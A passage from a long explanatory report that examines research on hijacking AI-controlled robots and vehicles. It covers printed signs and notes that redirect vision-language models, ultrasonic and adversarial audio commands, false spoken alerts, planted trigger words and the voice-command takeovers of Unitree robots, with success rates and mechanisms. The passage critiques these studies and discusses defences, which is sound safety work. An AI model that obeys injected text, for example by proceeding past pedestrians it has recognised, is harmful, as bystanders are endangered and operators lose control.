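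To find effective signs, the group first used a language model to generate short phrases and revise them based on the target model's responses. They then searched over phrases and colours together for a sign that worked across a whole set of images. The attack was black-box, but the attacker knew the target's standing instructions and could query it repeatedly.

For images that the group had not used in the search, the table shows the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal.

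| Task | Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | Choose the unsafe roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Search | Accept the wrong car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | Give the attacker's chosen action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen driving action far more often with the sign than without it. The sign had a much weaker effect on InternVL2.5, a smaller model with openly available weights, which gave the attacker's action in just over half of cases with the sign and a third without it. Both of these figures have a reported spread of about 15 percentage points, so the sign's real effect on this model could be small.

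The 82% does not measure how often GPT-4o chose to drive at pedestrians, because Burbano and colleagues picked scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision with either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and the chosen action was not always to proceed. They also judged the right action by DriveLM's most common answer over eleven runs on each image without a sign, rather than by an independent standard.

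The landing images are more directly about people. One roof was crowded and the other was empty, and GPT-4o chose the crowded one only when it had a sign on it. The group also ran a closed-loop test in a flight simulator, where the unsafe roof was covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign on the debris-covered roof diverted it in 92% of runs.

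Computed patches were much less effective than the signs in the landing task. A patch that filled 5.5% of the image raised the rate of unsafe choices from 0% to 10%, and one that filled 64% raised it to 40%. The group tested these patches on a third model, LLaVA, so the results are not directly comparable with those for the signs.

### A danger described and then ignored

In one driving scene, GPT-4o chose to brake because pedestrians were crossing. When the scene included a sign with an instruction to turn left, it chose to turn, although the pedestrians were still there. It explained that the traffic signal and road markings made a left turn appropriate. Burbano and colleagues report that it still identified the other vehicles, pedestrians and signals. In another scene, GPT-4o recognised a genuine stop sign and chose to stop, but an added sign made it choose to turn left instead.

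The group then printed signs and tested them with a small robotic vehicle in a university corridor. The model received images from the vehicle's front camera and gave commands such as continue or stop. The obstacle was another robotic vehicle, and the researchers made sure no people were present.

GPT-4o gave the attacker's command in about 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign nearby. For InternVL, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. These rates measure the models' answers to camera images, not collisions. In the cases without a sign, the researchers also removed the objects that had carried the signs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the words from that of the objects. A blank sheet in the same position would have been a better control.

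GPT-4o's explanation for one image is the clearest evidence that the sign's wording mattered. GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then told its own vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested "it is safe to move forward".

How often a vehicle would hit something also depends on how it combines successive commands. Suppose a robot makes five decisions as it approaches an obstacle, and any command other than the attacker's makes it stop and wait for help. If the errors were independent, an 88% error rate would still leave a 48% chance of stopping (1 − 0.88⁵, using the unrounded rate). At InternVL's 54%, the chance would be about 95%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same sign stays in view throughout the approach. The robot would also be less safe than these figures suggest if it started moving again as soon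 as the next command allowed.

### Signs that failed, and what the press reported

Some plain signs did not work. Burbano and colleagues show two scenes in which someone held up a sign telling the car to go ahead while pedestrians crossed, and DriveLM correctly chose to stop. One of these signs worked after the researchers changed its colours but kept the wording.

This shows that DriveLM does not follow every sign, but it isn't strong evidence about colour. GPT-4o can give different answers to the same question about the same image, so one failure followed by one success could be partly chance. UC Santa Cruz's own account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, describes the choice of words as the more important stage of the search. According to the same account, the sign's appearance can also determine whether it works, though the researchers do not yet know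 why.

Signs don't always need this much preparation. SceneTAP, an older method that writes a sign for one image without repeated testing, produced the attacker's action in 56% of GPT-4o's answers on the driving images used in the search, but only 6% on the landing images. A sign tailored to a single view can also fail when the robot moves and its view changes. When the group optimised landing signs for individual images, the signs succeeded 84% of the time on those images and 48% on new ones.

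Some press coverage left out these limits. TechRadar's *Road markers are a new target for hackers* states that devices "treat public text as commands without checking the intent", but the failed signs contradict this. A post by SCSC, a club for safety engineers, says the researchers tricked self-driving cars, but the researchers used a small robot and photographs of roads.

heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* has a headline about an autonomous car running over pedestrians, though the article notes that success varied greatly and that the danger was so far simulated. It gives a success rate of up to 95% for attacks on autonomous vehicles. That figure comes from the drone searching for a police car, not from the driving tests. The Decoder gives a more precise account of the crossing scene and explains that the model still recognised the pedestrians.

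### Tests on other models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested signs on other models, though neither directly replicated the CHAI experiments. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's workspace containing plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. They put a printed note on the table and asked three models to plan where the arm should place an item, but the arm did not carry out the plans. An attack counted as successful if the plan matched the note.

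The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day never changed the plan. Notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels never succeeded either, even though they pointed to a particular basket. Notes written as fake orders from an operator, a control system or a safety system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's command.

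More detailed commands did not protect the models. Notes meant to rewrite the sorting rule never worked when the operator just named a basket. When the operator spelled out the rule, these notes worked 20% of the time with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to replace.

The study's 5,670 trials covered only 567 distinct combinations of note, command, layout and model. The researchers ran each combination ten times, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible, so the repeats add little independent evidence. Combinations that differ only in layout also add little, because the layout made little difference to the results.

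The models' written explanations mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, which supports the view that the models read the text and followed it. The paper's account of Qwen is less reliable because it contradicts itself. The paper reports that Qwen complied whenever it mentioned a note, but also that Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks. The first claim may come from confusing the share of successful attacks in which Qwen mentioned the note with the share of mentions that led to success.

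These results are also hard to apply to a person in a robot's path. Several of the most effective notes were warnings not to use a basket, and obeying an unverified warning is often the cautious choice. A false "do not enter" sign would stop a robot needlessly. A sign usually endangers somebody only if it gives the robot permission to move despite a visible hazard, and the sorting task had no such hazard.

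Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with text that conflicted with a user's explicit instruction. The models read the text well but often used it in fewer than 10% of decisions. Those with better spatial perception were more likely to follow misleading text than helpful safety warnings. This is worse for people nearby than the reverse, since a robot using such a model might ignore a real warning and still follow text that falsely gives it permission.

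The group criticises the CHAI experiments for asking a model what the vehicle should do without giving it an instruction that conflicts with the sign. This omission may help explain why the success rates differ so much, because a model may be more likely to follow a sign when it has no other instruction. It can't be the whole explanation, since the sorting notes often overrode explicit commands. The wording of the text also seems to matter. The models in these sign tests all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

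Text can also delay a robot's decision without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines how text in a scene can make a model reason for longer. If the warehouse robot in the earlier example relied on such a model to brake, one extra second of reasoning would lengthen its stopping distance from about 1.6 m to 3.1 m.

### Whether the written decision controls the movement

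In the CHAI driving tests, the researchers scored the model's written answer. A vision-language-action model may write an explanation and also plan a path. The two need not agree, so a sign that changes the explanation might not change the movement.

*Commit2Drive* (2026) tested this link in SimLingo, the driving agent from the earlier experiment with patterned shirts. The researchers replaced SimLingo's written decision in 9,620 frames from simulated drives and had it plan the path again. The new path followed the inserted decision 32% of the time on average. It followed a decision to accelerate 67% of the time but a decision to stop only 29% of the time, which is bad for safety. The text had some influence, since inserting "accelerate" instead of "slow" raised the planned final speed by 3.1 m/s on average.

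Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found an even weaker link between what a model recognizes and what it does in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. When they placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane in simulation, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into them. The obstacle was easy to identify from the model's internal image features, and the written reasoning often named it.

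The researchers changed or removed one input at a time to find out what controlled the plan. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the written reasoning had the smallest effect. In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 m.

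The failure persisted when the model could replan as it approached. In 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, it slowed by about 2 m/s but still made contact in 13. It made no contact when the vehicle ahead kept moving.

These tests involved no hostile signs, and the results described here are for vehicles and other objects, not people. They still show that a model can register a hazard and fail to avoid it without any attack, so a test of a sign needs matching runs without the sign. The results also suggest that a sign that changed only Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning would have little effect on its path. A sign might still affect the path directly through the image, but Cercola and colleagues did not test this.

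### Separate checks and commercial vehicles

A separate collision check could stop a robot even if a sign had misled its language model. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) suggests how much prediction can help. In its simulated drives, a language-guided car that relied on a written description of the scene collided in 26.0% of runs (counting each car's run separately). With predictions of what would happen after each possible action, the rate fell to 2.4%. With a much simpler prediction, which assumed that other vehicles would keep their speed, it was 2.8%.

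The study did not test hostile signs, so the improvement doesn't show resistance to an attack. Predictions would protect against a sign only if the language model could not overrule them. A check designed to prevent one kind of collision can also overrule a requested stop. The simpler prediction often treated slowing down as dangerous because a car behind might hit the vehicle, and the vehicle stopped for only 90 of 100 requests to stop. With the more detailed prediction, it stopped for all 100.

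In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), carmakers and their suppliers describe systems in which a sign would have less influence than in the CHAI experiments. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems, said the attack would matter only if a vehicle relied on a single model for everything from sensing to control. The company combines several models with separate safety rules. In a simplified example, its camera, radar and lidar systems vote on whether to brake, and the majority decides. Radar and lidar don't read printed words, so if a sign misled only the camera system, the vehicle would still brake as long as both of the others detected the person.

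Mobileye's reply describes a design but gives no test results. A source at an unnamed self-driving company told Ismail that no production car had yet been controlled by a vision-language model alone. If that is right, the CHAI results do not apply to any production car on the road in February 2026. They are more relevant to research vehicles and other robots that move or stop based on a model's answer. Even in those robots, a sign that changes the model's answer would not prevent a separate safety-rated sensor from triggering a stop.

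## Spoken commands and the spoken stop

A robot's language model usually receives speech as text, much as it receives the words on a sign. But sound can reach a robot from behind a shelf, people can't always hear it, and speaking may be a bystander's only quick way to stop the machine. A robot that obeys any voice will also obey an attacker's, but making it discount voices may cause it to ignore a real warning.

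### From the microphone to the wheels

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, built a full voice-control system for a small wheeled robot in a simulator. Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribed the words. A language model used the transcript to choose a labelled action, such as moving to zone A or zone B, and a fixed rule converted the label into a wheel speed.

An attacker can interfere with this chain in several ways. An unauthorised person can give an ordinary command, which every step will process correctly because none checks who spoke. An inaudible command exploits the microphone's circuitry to add words to the recording that nobody in the room heard. Other sounds corrupt the transcript or leave it empty, so a real request never reaches the language model. Speech can also change how the language model treats later requests, even if the recogniser transcribes those requests accurately.

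### Ordinary commands from an unauthorised speaker

In Dorzhiev's audio test, each of three recordings contained words meant to send the robot to zone B instead of zone A. The robot headed for zone B in all 30 runs with two of the recordings and in 29 of 30 with the third. The remaining run timed out. Whisper's transcript of the third recording had a word error rate of 92% but still included the new destination.

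The transcription errors may even have helped the attack. When Dorzhiev typed much the same instruction, it succeeded in only 61 of 100 runs, and another 15 timed out. The two tests differed in other ways, but such errors are not a reliable defence.

The 90 audio runs amount to only three recordings, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent runs would be. Dorzhiev made each recording with synthetic speech, transcribed it once and reused the transcript. The speech never travelled through a room, so the test doesn't measure the effect of distance, echo or background noise.

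The danger to people depends on what a command controls. *SoK* describes cars whose voice commands set a destination. A false destination would send such a car to the wrong place, but its planner would still have to avoid people on the way. On Dorzhiev's robot, the command sets the wheel speed directly, so a person's safety would depend on a separate obstacle check. Dorzhiev measured only where the robot headed, not whether a spoken command could override such a check.

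Some designs have no separate check for obstacles. In another of Dorzhiev's experiments, software turned lidar distances into a written description, and a language model used it to decide whether to go forward, turn or stop. If spoken commands reached the same model, it would have to weigh a command to advance against text reporting an obstacle. Dorzhiev tested speech and false lidar readings separately, and the false readings all added obstacles, so they caused needless turns and stops.

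### Commands that people cannot hear

Researchers have known since at least 2017, when a project called DolphinAttack demonstrated it, that ultrasound can carry commands to a voice assistant. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, explain the mechanism. A perfect microphone would produce a signal proportional to the incoming sound, but real circuits add a small part proportional to its square. Suppose an attacker plays an ultrasonic tone whose strength follows a speech signal v, so that the sound is (1 + v)cos(ωt). Squaring it gives

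(1 + v)²cos²(ωt) = ½(1 + v)² + ½(1 + v)²cos(2ωt).

The last term has too high a frequency to pass the microphone's filter. The other term expands to ½ + v + ½v², which is a constant, the speech, and some distortion that is small when v is small. The recogniser then transcribes speech that nobody heard. *Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) points out that such attacks exploit the hardware and don't need a machine-learning system to work. It also notes that DolphinAttack worked on a wide range of devices, including Audi vehicles.

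Range and obstacles limit these attacks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues give a range of 1.75 m for DolphinAttack and 7.62 m for a later method that divided the speech among several loudspeakers. A laser shone on a microphone can produce a false voice signal from 110 m away, but it needs a clear line of sight.

Vibrations in a solid surface can get around barriers that block ultrasound in air. SurfingAttack had earlier sent commands this way, but the sound becomes distorted because different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compensated for the distortion and, in physical tests, sent commands through a table to the voice assistants on six smartphones lying on it. The median activation rates were above 89.8%. A robot arm with its microphone on a workbench might be similarly exposed, but a robot driving around a warehouse would probably be much harder to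 reach this way.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested sound injection on a real robot in *Phantom Menace*. One of four vision-language-action models controlled a Franka arm, which received instructions through a microphone and moved blocks. The attack added a false instruction not to move. With OpenVLA-OFT, the arm completed its task in eight of ten trials without the attack and in none with it. With OpenVLA, completed trials fell from five to three, which could easily be chance.

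The experiment shows that an injected voice can disrupt a real arm, but an unfinished task doesn't prove that the arm stood still. Lu, Chen and colleagues also saw arms drop objects, hit things and move erratically across all their sensor attacks, including those on the cameras.

### Sound that silences a request

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, computed a short sound that made a speech model produce no text. They tested it on Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, which combine a speech encoder with a language model. As with an adversarial patch, they computed one sound with full knowledge of the model and reused it on recordings they had not used to compute it.

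A clip of about three seconds made Qwen2-Audio output nothing for essentially every recording. It silenced Granite-Speech for 98.5% of recordings when the model chose the most likely next word at each step, but for only 46.0% when the model compared several possible transcripts. A much shorter clip silenced neither model. The group also computed clips meant to silence a model only for speakers of a particular gender or language. On a robot, such a clip could disable the spoken stop for some bystanders but not others.

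The group joined the clip digitally to the start of each recording. An attacker in a warehouse would have to play it through the air, either just before somebody shouted or repeatedly. The robot's microphone would pick up echoes and motor noise as well. These results show a weakness in two speech models, but they don't measure how often the attack would work on a robot.

If a robot loses the transcript of an order to start moving, it may stay where it is, but if it is already moving and loses the transcript of a request to stop, that request won't change its course.

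A robot may move even if it doesn't receive an instruction to do so. When Lu, Chen and colleagues used noise to drown out the instruction to a real robot arm, OpenVLA-OFT completed the task in seven of ten trials, while π0 completed none. In simulation without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of tasks in one set and 10.2% in another. The researchers explain that some scenes are paired with only one instruction, so the model can infer the task from the image.

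*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports a similar problem. Given an empty instruction, six versions of robot-control models still completed tasks in 2.5% to 94.0% of episodes, depending on the version. Software could hold the robot still whenever the instruction is empty, but that rule would not stop the robot if a corrupted transcript gave it a nonsense instruction.

### Speech that changes how a model treats requests

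Sound can also change the task a speech model performs. Ma and colleagues computed audio clips that made a model ignore its written instruction and do something else, such as a different language task. The model still produced fluent output, so this would be harder to notice than if it had produced nothing.

In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of harmless remarks, such as a question about the weather, so that five speech models gave harmful answers. The attacks used full knowledge of the models, and average success rates were between 60% and 78%. People could still understand the original remarks. The attacks produced harmful text, which would cause physical harm only if a robot's software acted on it.

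The table shows how close each audio experiment came to a real robot.

| Study | Effect | How the sound reached the system | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorzhiev | Ordinary command | Synthetic recording, transcribed once | Simulated wheeled robot |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | Inaudible command | Vibrations through a table | Six smartphones |
| Lu, Chen and colleagues | False instruction or noise | Signals injected into a real microphone | Robot arm |
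| Ma and colleagues | Silence or a changed task | Clip joined to recordings | Two speech models |
| Dingeto and colleagues | Harmful answer | Altered recording | Five speech models |

### False alarms in a simulated household

An attacker may be able to disrupt a robot with only a false warning in plain language. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this on a simulated home robot. At each decision, a vision-language model received a computer-generated image of a household scene, a task, the conversation so far and a typed line presented as a transcript from the microphone. The model then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person. The test used no sound or moving robot, so it measured only the model's decisions.

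The researchers used Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. Of their 15 phrases, eight were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and seven were reports of hazards such as smoke or a hand in the workspace. Without a false alert, the models chose to stop in fewer than 0.5% of trials, so the alerts caused nearly all the stops.

Each model worked under one of seven standing instructions, one of which treated audio as trustworthy while the other six restricted it. The table gives averages over the four models for the five phrases that caused the most stops. "Any disruption" includes stops, needless calls to a person, and replies that acknowledged the message without continuing the task.

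| Standing instruction | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust audio | 68% | 72% |
| Obey only registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Become cautious but don't stop | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% |
| Distrust all audio | 12% | 41% |
| Wait for three consistent signals in five seconds | 9% | 41% |

The 68% applies only to the most effective phrases. Across all 15 phrases, models that trusted audio stopped in 9.6% to 40.4% of trials, depending on the model.

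Some protective instructions backfired. Qwen stopped more often when told to obey only registered voices (94%, compared with 84% when it trusted audio), because a typed transcript contains no voice to check. InternVL's stopping rate rose from 45% to 71% when it was told to check warnings against the camera.

The disruption figures are less reliable than the figures for hard stops. When told to distrust audio, Qwen stopped in 10% of trials but caused some disruption in 98%, mostly by acknowledging the message. Steinberg and Gal estimate that the false alerts added only 31.5 percentage points, which implies that Qwen was disruptive in about two thirds of trials with no alert. But elsewhere they give that rate as 5% to 25%, or as 9.8% to 59.8%. An acknowledgement may also only delay the robot by one step, not stop it.

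False alerts had a larger effect during conversations than on isolated decisions. Qwen stopped in 28.2% of trials with an isolated decision and in 87.0% of turns with an alert in a four-turn conversation. Steinberg and Gal suggest that a model's earlier reasoning about safety makes it more likely to stop later. The conversations also repeated the alerts, so their accumulation may explain part of the increase.

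Spoken commands can also fail when a person really wants the robot to stop. The single word "stop" halted the robot in only 10.4% of trials across all models and standing instructions. Repeating an alert didn't reliably help. Qwen stopped 70.0% of the time after one alert, but only 45.8% when the same alert came twice and 43.3% when it came three times. With two different alerts, it stopped 90.0% of the time. Steinberg and Gal propose that models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. A frightened person is likely to shout the same word again, which may be less effective with some models than adding a different warning.

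### Whether distrust makes a robot ignore real warnings

Steinberg and Gal conclude that an instruction to distrust audio also makes a robot ignore genuine hazards. They report that "hazard retention" under that instruction was below 7% in all four models and only 0.6% for GPT-5-Nano. The size of the safety loss is unknown because the paper neither defines the measure nor gives the corresponding rate when the models trusted audio.

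The definition could make a large difference. When the operator's instructions and other speech were in the same transcript, warnings of a gas leak led to a hard stop in 5.0% of trials on average but to some disruptive response in 59.0%. Calling a person may be a better response to a gas leak than freezing, but it would count as a failure if only hard stops were measured.

If hazard retention counts only hard stops, the loss may be modest. The seven hazard reports caused hard stops in an average of 4.0% of trials across all seven standing instructions. If each instruction had the same number of trials, the rate under the instruction to trust audio was at most 28%, which would require the other six instructions to have produced no hard stops. The paper also reports a rate of 1.6% for Qwen in "control conditions", but those contained no alerts, so it is unclear what the model was responding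 to.

The hazard reports also used the same phrases as the false alerts. A proper test would pair true warnings with real dangers, include matching scenes without the danger, and measure the response to both under every standing instruction.

There are also reasons to expect a trade-off apart from these numbers. The distrustful instruction told the models not to act on any commands, warnings or safety signals from the microphone, so a model that followed it would ignore real warnings too. More generally, if a hazard is out of the camera's view and a true warning produces the same transcript as a false one, the model has identical information in both cases and must stop with the same probability. Any instruction that lowers that probability for false warnings lowers it equally for true ones.

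The argument is weaker when the camera can see the danger. A model could reject a report of a spill when the camera shows a dry floor and still respond to a real spill. Steinberg and Gal suggest that models already do this, because the report that caused the most hard stops described an overheating motor, which a model can't check with a camera. But a camera can't see a gas leak either, and reports of one caused few hard stops, so visibility explains only part of the pattern.

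A spoken stop protects against a vision failure only if the robot obeys it without confirmation from the vision system. Suppose a worker's clothing hides them from the robot's detector, and a colleague sees the robot approaching and shouts. If the robot acts only on warnings that its camera confirms, it will ignore the shout because it hasn't detected the worker.

Requiring more warnings before the robot stops creates a different problem, because the robot keeps moving in the meantime. The warehouse robot in the earlier example moves at 1.5 m/s, so it would travel 3 m if somebody took two seconds to shout three times. An attacker with a loudspeaker could also meet the requirement easily.

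### Authentication and a separate stop channel

Steinberg and Gal limit their claim to protective instructions written for the language model. They suggest that voice authentication before transcription, a hardware interlock or a separate safety classifier might avoid the trade-off, but they tested none of these.

The suggestion makes sense because each of these would add information missing from the transcript. Authentication could distinguish an operator's voice from a stranger's, but it would not show whether a warning was true. The robot might ignore a warning from a visitor who saw somebody in danger, because the visitor's voice would not be registered.

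An attacker might also imitate a registered voice. Liu, Zhu and colleagues took the owner's vocal features from a short recording and added them to their inaudible commands so that the commands could pass a phone's voice check. Their results are for phones, but a robot with a similar check could have the same weakness.

A robot could require authentication for commands that start or speed up movement but accept a stop command from anyone. An attacker could still halt the robot repeatedly, but could not use a fake voice to set it moving unless the authentication failed. This would suit a warehouse robot that can safely stand still. It would be less suitable for drones and robot arms, because a drone can't simply cut its motors in flight and an arm may be holding something heavy.

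A stop command could bypass the language model through a separate channel, such as an emergency-stop button or a recogniser that halts the robot when it detects one of a few stop words. The recogniser would still need to pick out the word over noise, and false stops would remain possible. But no standing instruction, earlier conversation or written sign could cause the language model to override the stop.

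### When a robot receives a stop and keeps moving

Lu, Chen and colleagues also report something close to an ignored spoken stop. When given the false instruction not to move, the arm still completed its task in nine of ten trials with π0 and nine of ten with π0-FAST. They count this as resilience against an attack, but if a person in danger had spoken the same words, the arm would have failed to obey.

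A result of nine in ten is consistent with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. The experimenters added the instruction to the original command instead of giving it while the arm was moving, and they did not put a person in the arm's path. The test still shows that an instruction picked up by a real microphone can fail to prevent the movement it forbids.

*DeRail* (2026) describes the same problem in a simulated robot that was switched to the instruction "remain still" partway through a task. The researchers had trained the robot's model on that instruction, but the robot often failed to stop. If its gripper was already close to an object, the robot tended to grasp it anyway.

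The researchers attribute this to the training examples. In ordinary demonstrations, a gripper near an object nearly always goes on to pick it up, so the image predicts the next movement more strongly than the words do. The effect also appeared when the new instruction named a different task. One model, π0.5, completed the new task 90.0% of the time after an early switch and 34.4% after a late one. In the general switching tests, the researchers deleted any movements still waiting from the old instruction, so leftover movements don't explain the decline.

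In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in models trained not to carry out a particular task. Some of these models never turned on a simulated stove when they controlled the arm from the start, but turned it on every time when they took over from another model halfway through. The models learned this prohibition in training, not from a spoken request, but the result shows why a test that begins with a stationary robot can miss a failure to stop.

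Stopping the task was not always safe either, since some models left it unfinished but dropped a bottle they were holding. Liu, Wang and colleagues then trained a model to hold still at every stage of the prohibited task. When it took over midway, it completed the prohibited task in 1.3% of episodes, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and the group recorded no drops or similar incidents. The training covered chosen tasks in simulation, so it doesn't show that the arm would obey an unexpected stop whatever task it was doing.

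*VITA-E* (2025) trains the response to a spoken interruption more directly. It inserts requests such as "Stop!" at random points in recorded robot movements and trains the language model to reply with a special halt signal, a command to end the current action immediately. The movement model therefore does not have to interpret "stop" as one more task, but the robot still halts only if the language model produces the signal.

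A robot that obeys a spoken stop may still react too late. Each second that the warehouse robot spends processing a shout adds 1.5 m to its stopping distance. In the audio test, Dorzhiev allowed eight seconds for each response, and two of the 120 runs timed out even though the transcripts were ready beforehand. That limit is not a measure of the typical delay, but a warehouse robot that took the full eight seconds would travel about 13 m before it stopped.

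## What commercial robots and accident records show

In late 2025, on stage at the Shanghai hacking competition GEEKCon, researchers took over a commercial humanoid robot by talking to it, and a robot under their control then struck a mannequin. Speech can therefore lead to a physical attack by a commercial robot, but the demonstration doesn't show that speech can stop a robot noticing a person, because the researchers took control of the robot's software and didn't interfere with its perception.

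### The GEEKCon demonstration

The fullest account is a blog post, Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai, of the cybersecurity company DARKNAVY, gained full control of a humanoid robot through voice interaction alone. The robot, made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200). The attack then spread over a short-range wireless link to a second robot, which was not connected to the internet, and they had control of that one too in less than three minutes. On their command, one of the hacked robots walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground. It is unclear from the post which robot threw the punch.

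Other accounts of the punch are also second-hand. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* quotes an article that credits Yicai, a Chinese business news service. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a paper by the investment firm Activant Capital, cites the South China Morning Post and says the robot hit the mannequin over the head. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that compromised robots at GEEKCon spread attacks to other robots, but does not mention a mannequin.

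*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), a Yicai report from December 2025, describes a different demonstration by the same company. According to the report, Qu took about a minute to gain control of a Unitree humanoid. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The report doesn't mention a voice command or GEEKCon.

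A single spoken or typed sentence could get past the restrictions on the robot's language model and lead to full control of its operating system, according to Qu's abstract for *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk for the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. The attack exploited the model's ability to reach the underlying software as well as choose the robot's actions.

A better person detector would not have prevented this. Someone who controls the operating system can make the robot walk towards a person its cameras have correctly located, and can also disable ordinary software that would have stopped it. The loss of the controller in the Yicai demonstration is also a problem, because an operator may rely on it to halt the robot. Qiao does not report whether a separate emergency stop would have worked.

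Some demonstrations that seem to depend on a spoken word also require earlier tampering. heise's *39C3*, a report on the Hamburg talk, describes a robot that punched a test dummy when it received a codeword, after the researchers had altered its control software. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports on a research test, not an accident, in which computer scientists planted a secret code word in a robot's AI model. In both cases, somebody had to install the trigger word first, so a stranger could not use it on an untouched robot.

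None of these accounts includes a reply from Unitree about GEEKCon, but the company has responded to other findings. When the DARKNAVY researchers reported a weakness in the robot's radio control, Unitree told them it could fix the problem only in its next generation of hardware, leaving existing robots exposed. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier wireless flaw in four Unitree models. Two other researchers made that flaw public in September 2025, after the company stopped answering them in July.

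Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025 and seems to have become better at handling security reports. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* describes how Unitree fixed a flaw in its cloud service within about two months in 2026 and paid a total of $5,000 to the researcher who found that flaw and others.

### A robot dog that took orders from its surroundings

A demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 comes closer to the attacks in earlier sections. A team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, behave aggressively. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the attack used only input through the robot's standard camera and microphone. The team did not break into the robot's controller, steal a password or change its software.

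In one test, the robot treated phrases spoken nearby as part of its instructions and could then select more aggressive behaviour. The team compared its behaviour before, during and after the speech, which gives some evidence that the words caused the change. In another test, the robot read a printed code containing an instruction to run up to a person and jump. This is a visual prompt injection, like the signs in the CHAI study, but it was used on a commercial robot and the instruction targeted a person.

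The robot had to find the person to follow the instruction, so the printed code did not work by hiding anyone. BT6 also concluded that an attacker could disable the robot's object detection by combining roles assigned to it, which would be more like the failure a hiding pattern causes.

BT6 describes three kinds of failure. An outside instruction may make the robot move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety requirements, or an attacker may replace the operator as the source of its commands. Earlier input may also make the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands, which could include a spoken "stop".

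The evidence is still limited. Antipov's headline describes the robot as attacking a person, but the article doesn't give the number of trials or describe any injury. The team ran the robot with two of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models, so the results may not apply to a Go2 that runs other software.

### What the incident records contain

Incident databases are meant to collect harm that occurs in ordinary use, unlike demonstrations, which show what experts can do when they choose the time and place. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories about AI and uses AI to summarise and label them. Its entries are useful for finding cases but are not investigations.

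Some entries record a weakness but no injury, such as OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* (2025), which covers a disclosure by security researchers. Counting entries about robots would therefore overstate the number of people hurt.

Titles can also be misleading. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) is nominally about robots on show at a Beijing conference, but the explanation given for its label describes a robot store attendant that reacted aggressively when somebody pushed it. Anyone searching by title would probably miss this case, though it involved a push rather than a visual pattern or voice command.

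Attacks on commercial robots do happen outside demonstrations. Activant Capital cites Incident 842 in the AI Incident Database, in which strangers reportedly took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, drove them around people's homes and chased pets. The attackers seized the vacuums' cameras and controls but did not deceive their perception.

None of these records describes a robot or vehicle hitting someone because of a patch, a sign or a voice command. They are only a handful of entries, so a full search of both databases and of official crash investigations could find such a case.

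### Accidents without an attacker

In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode failed to stop for a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

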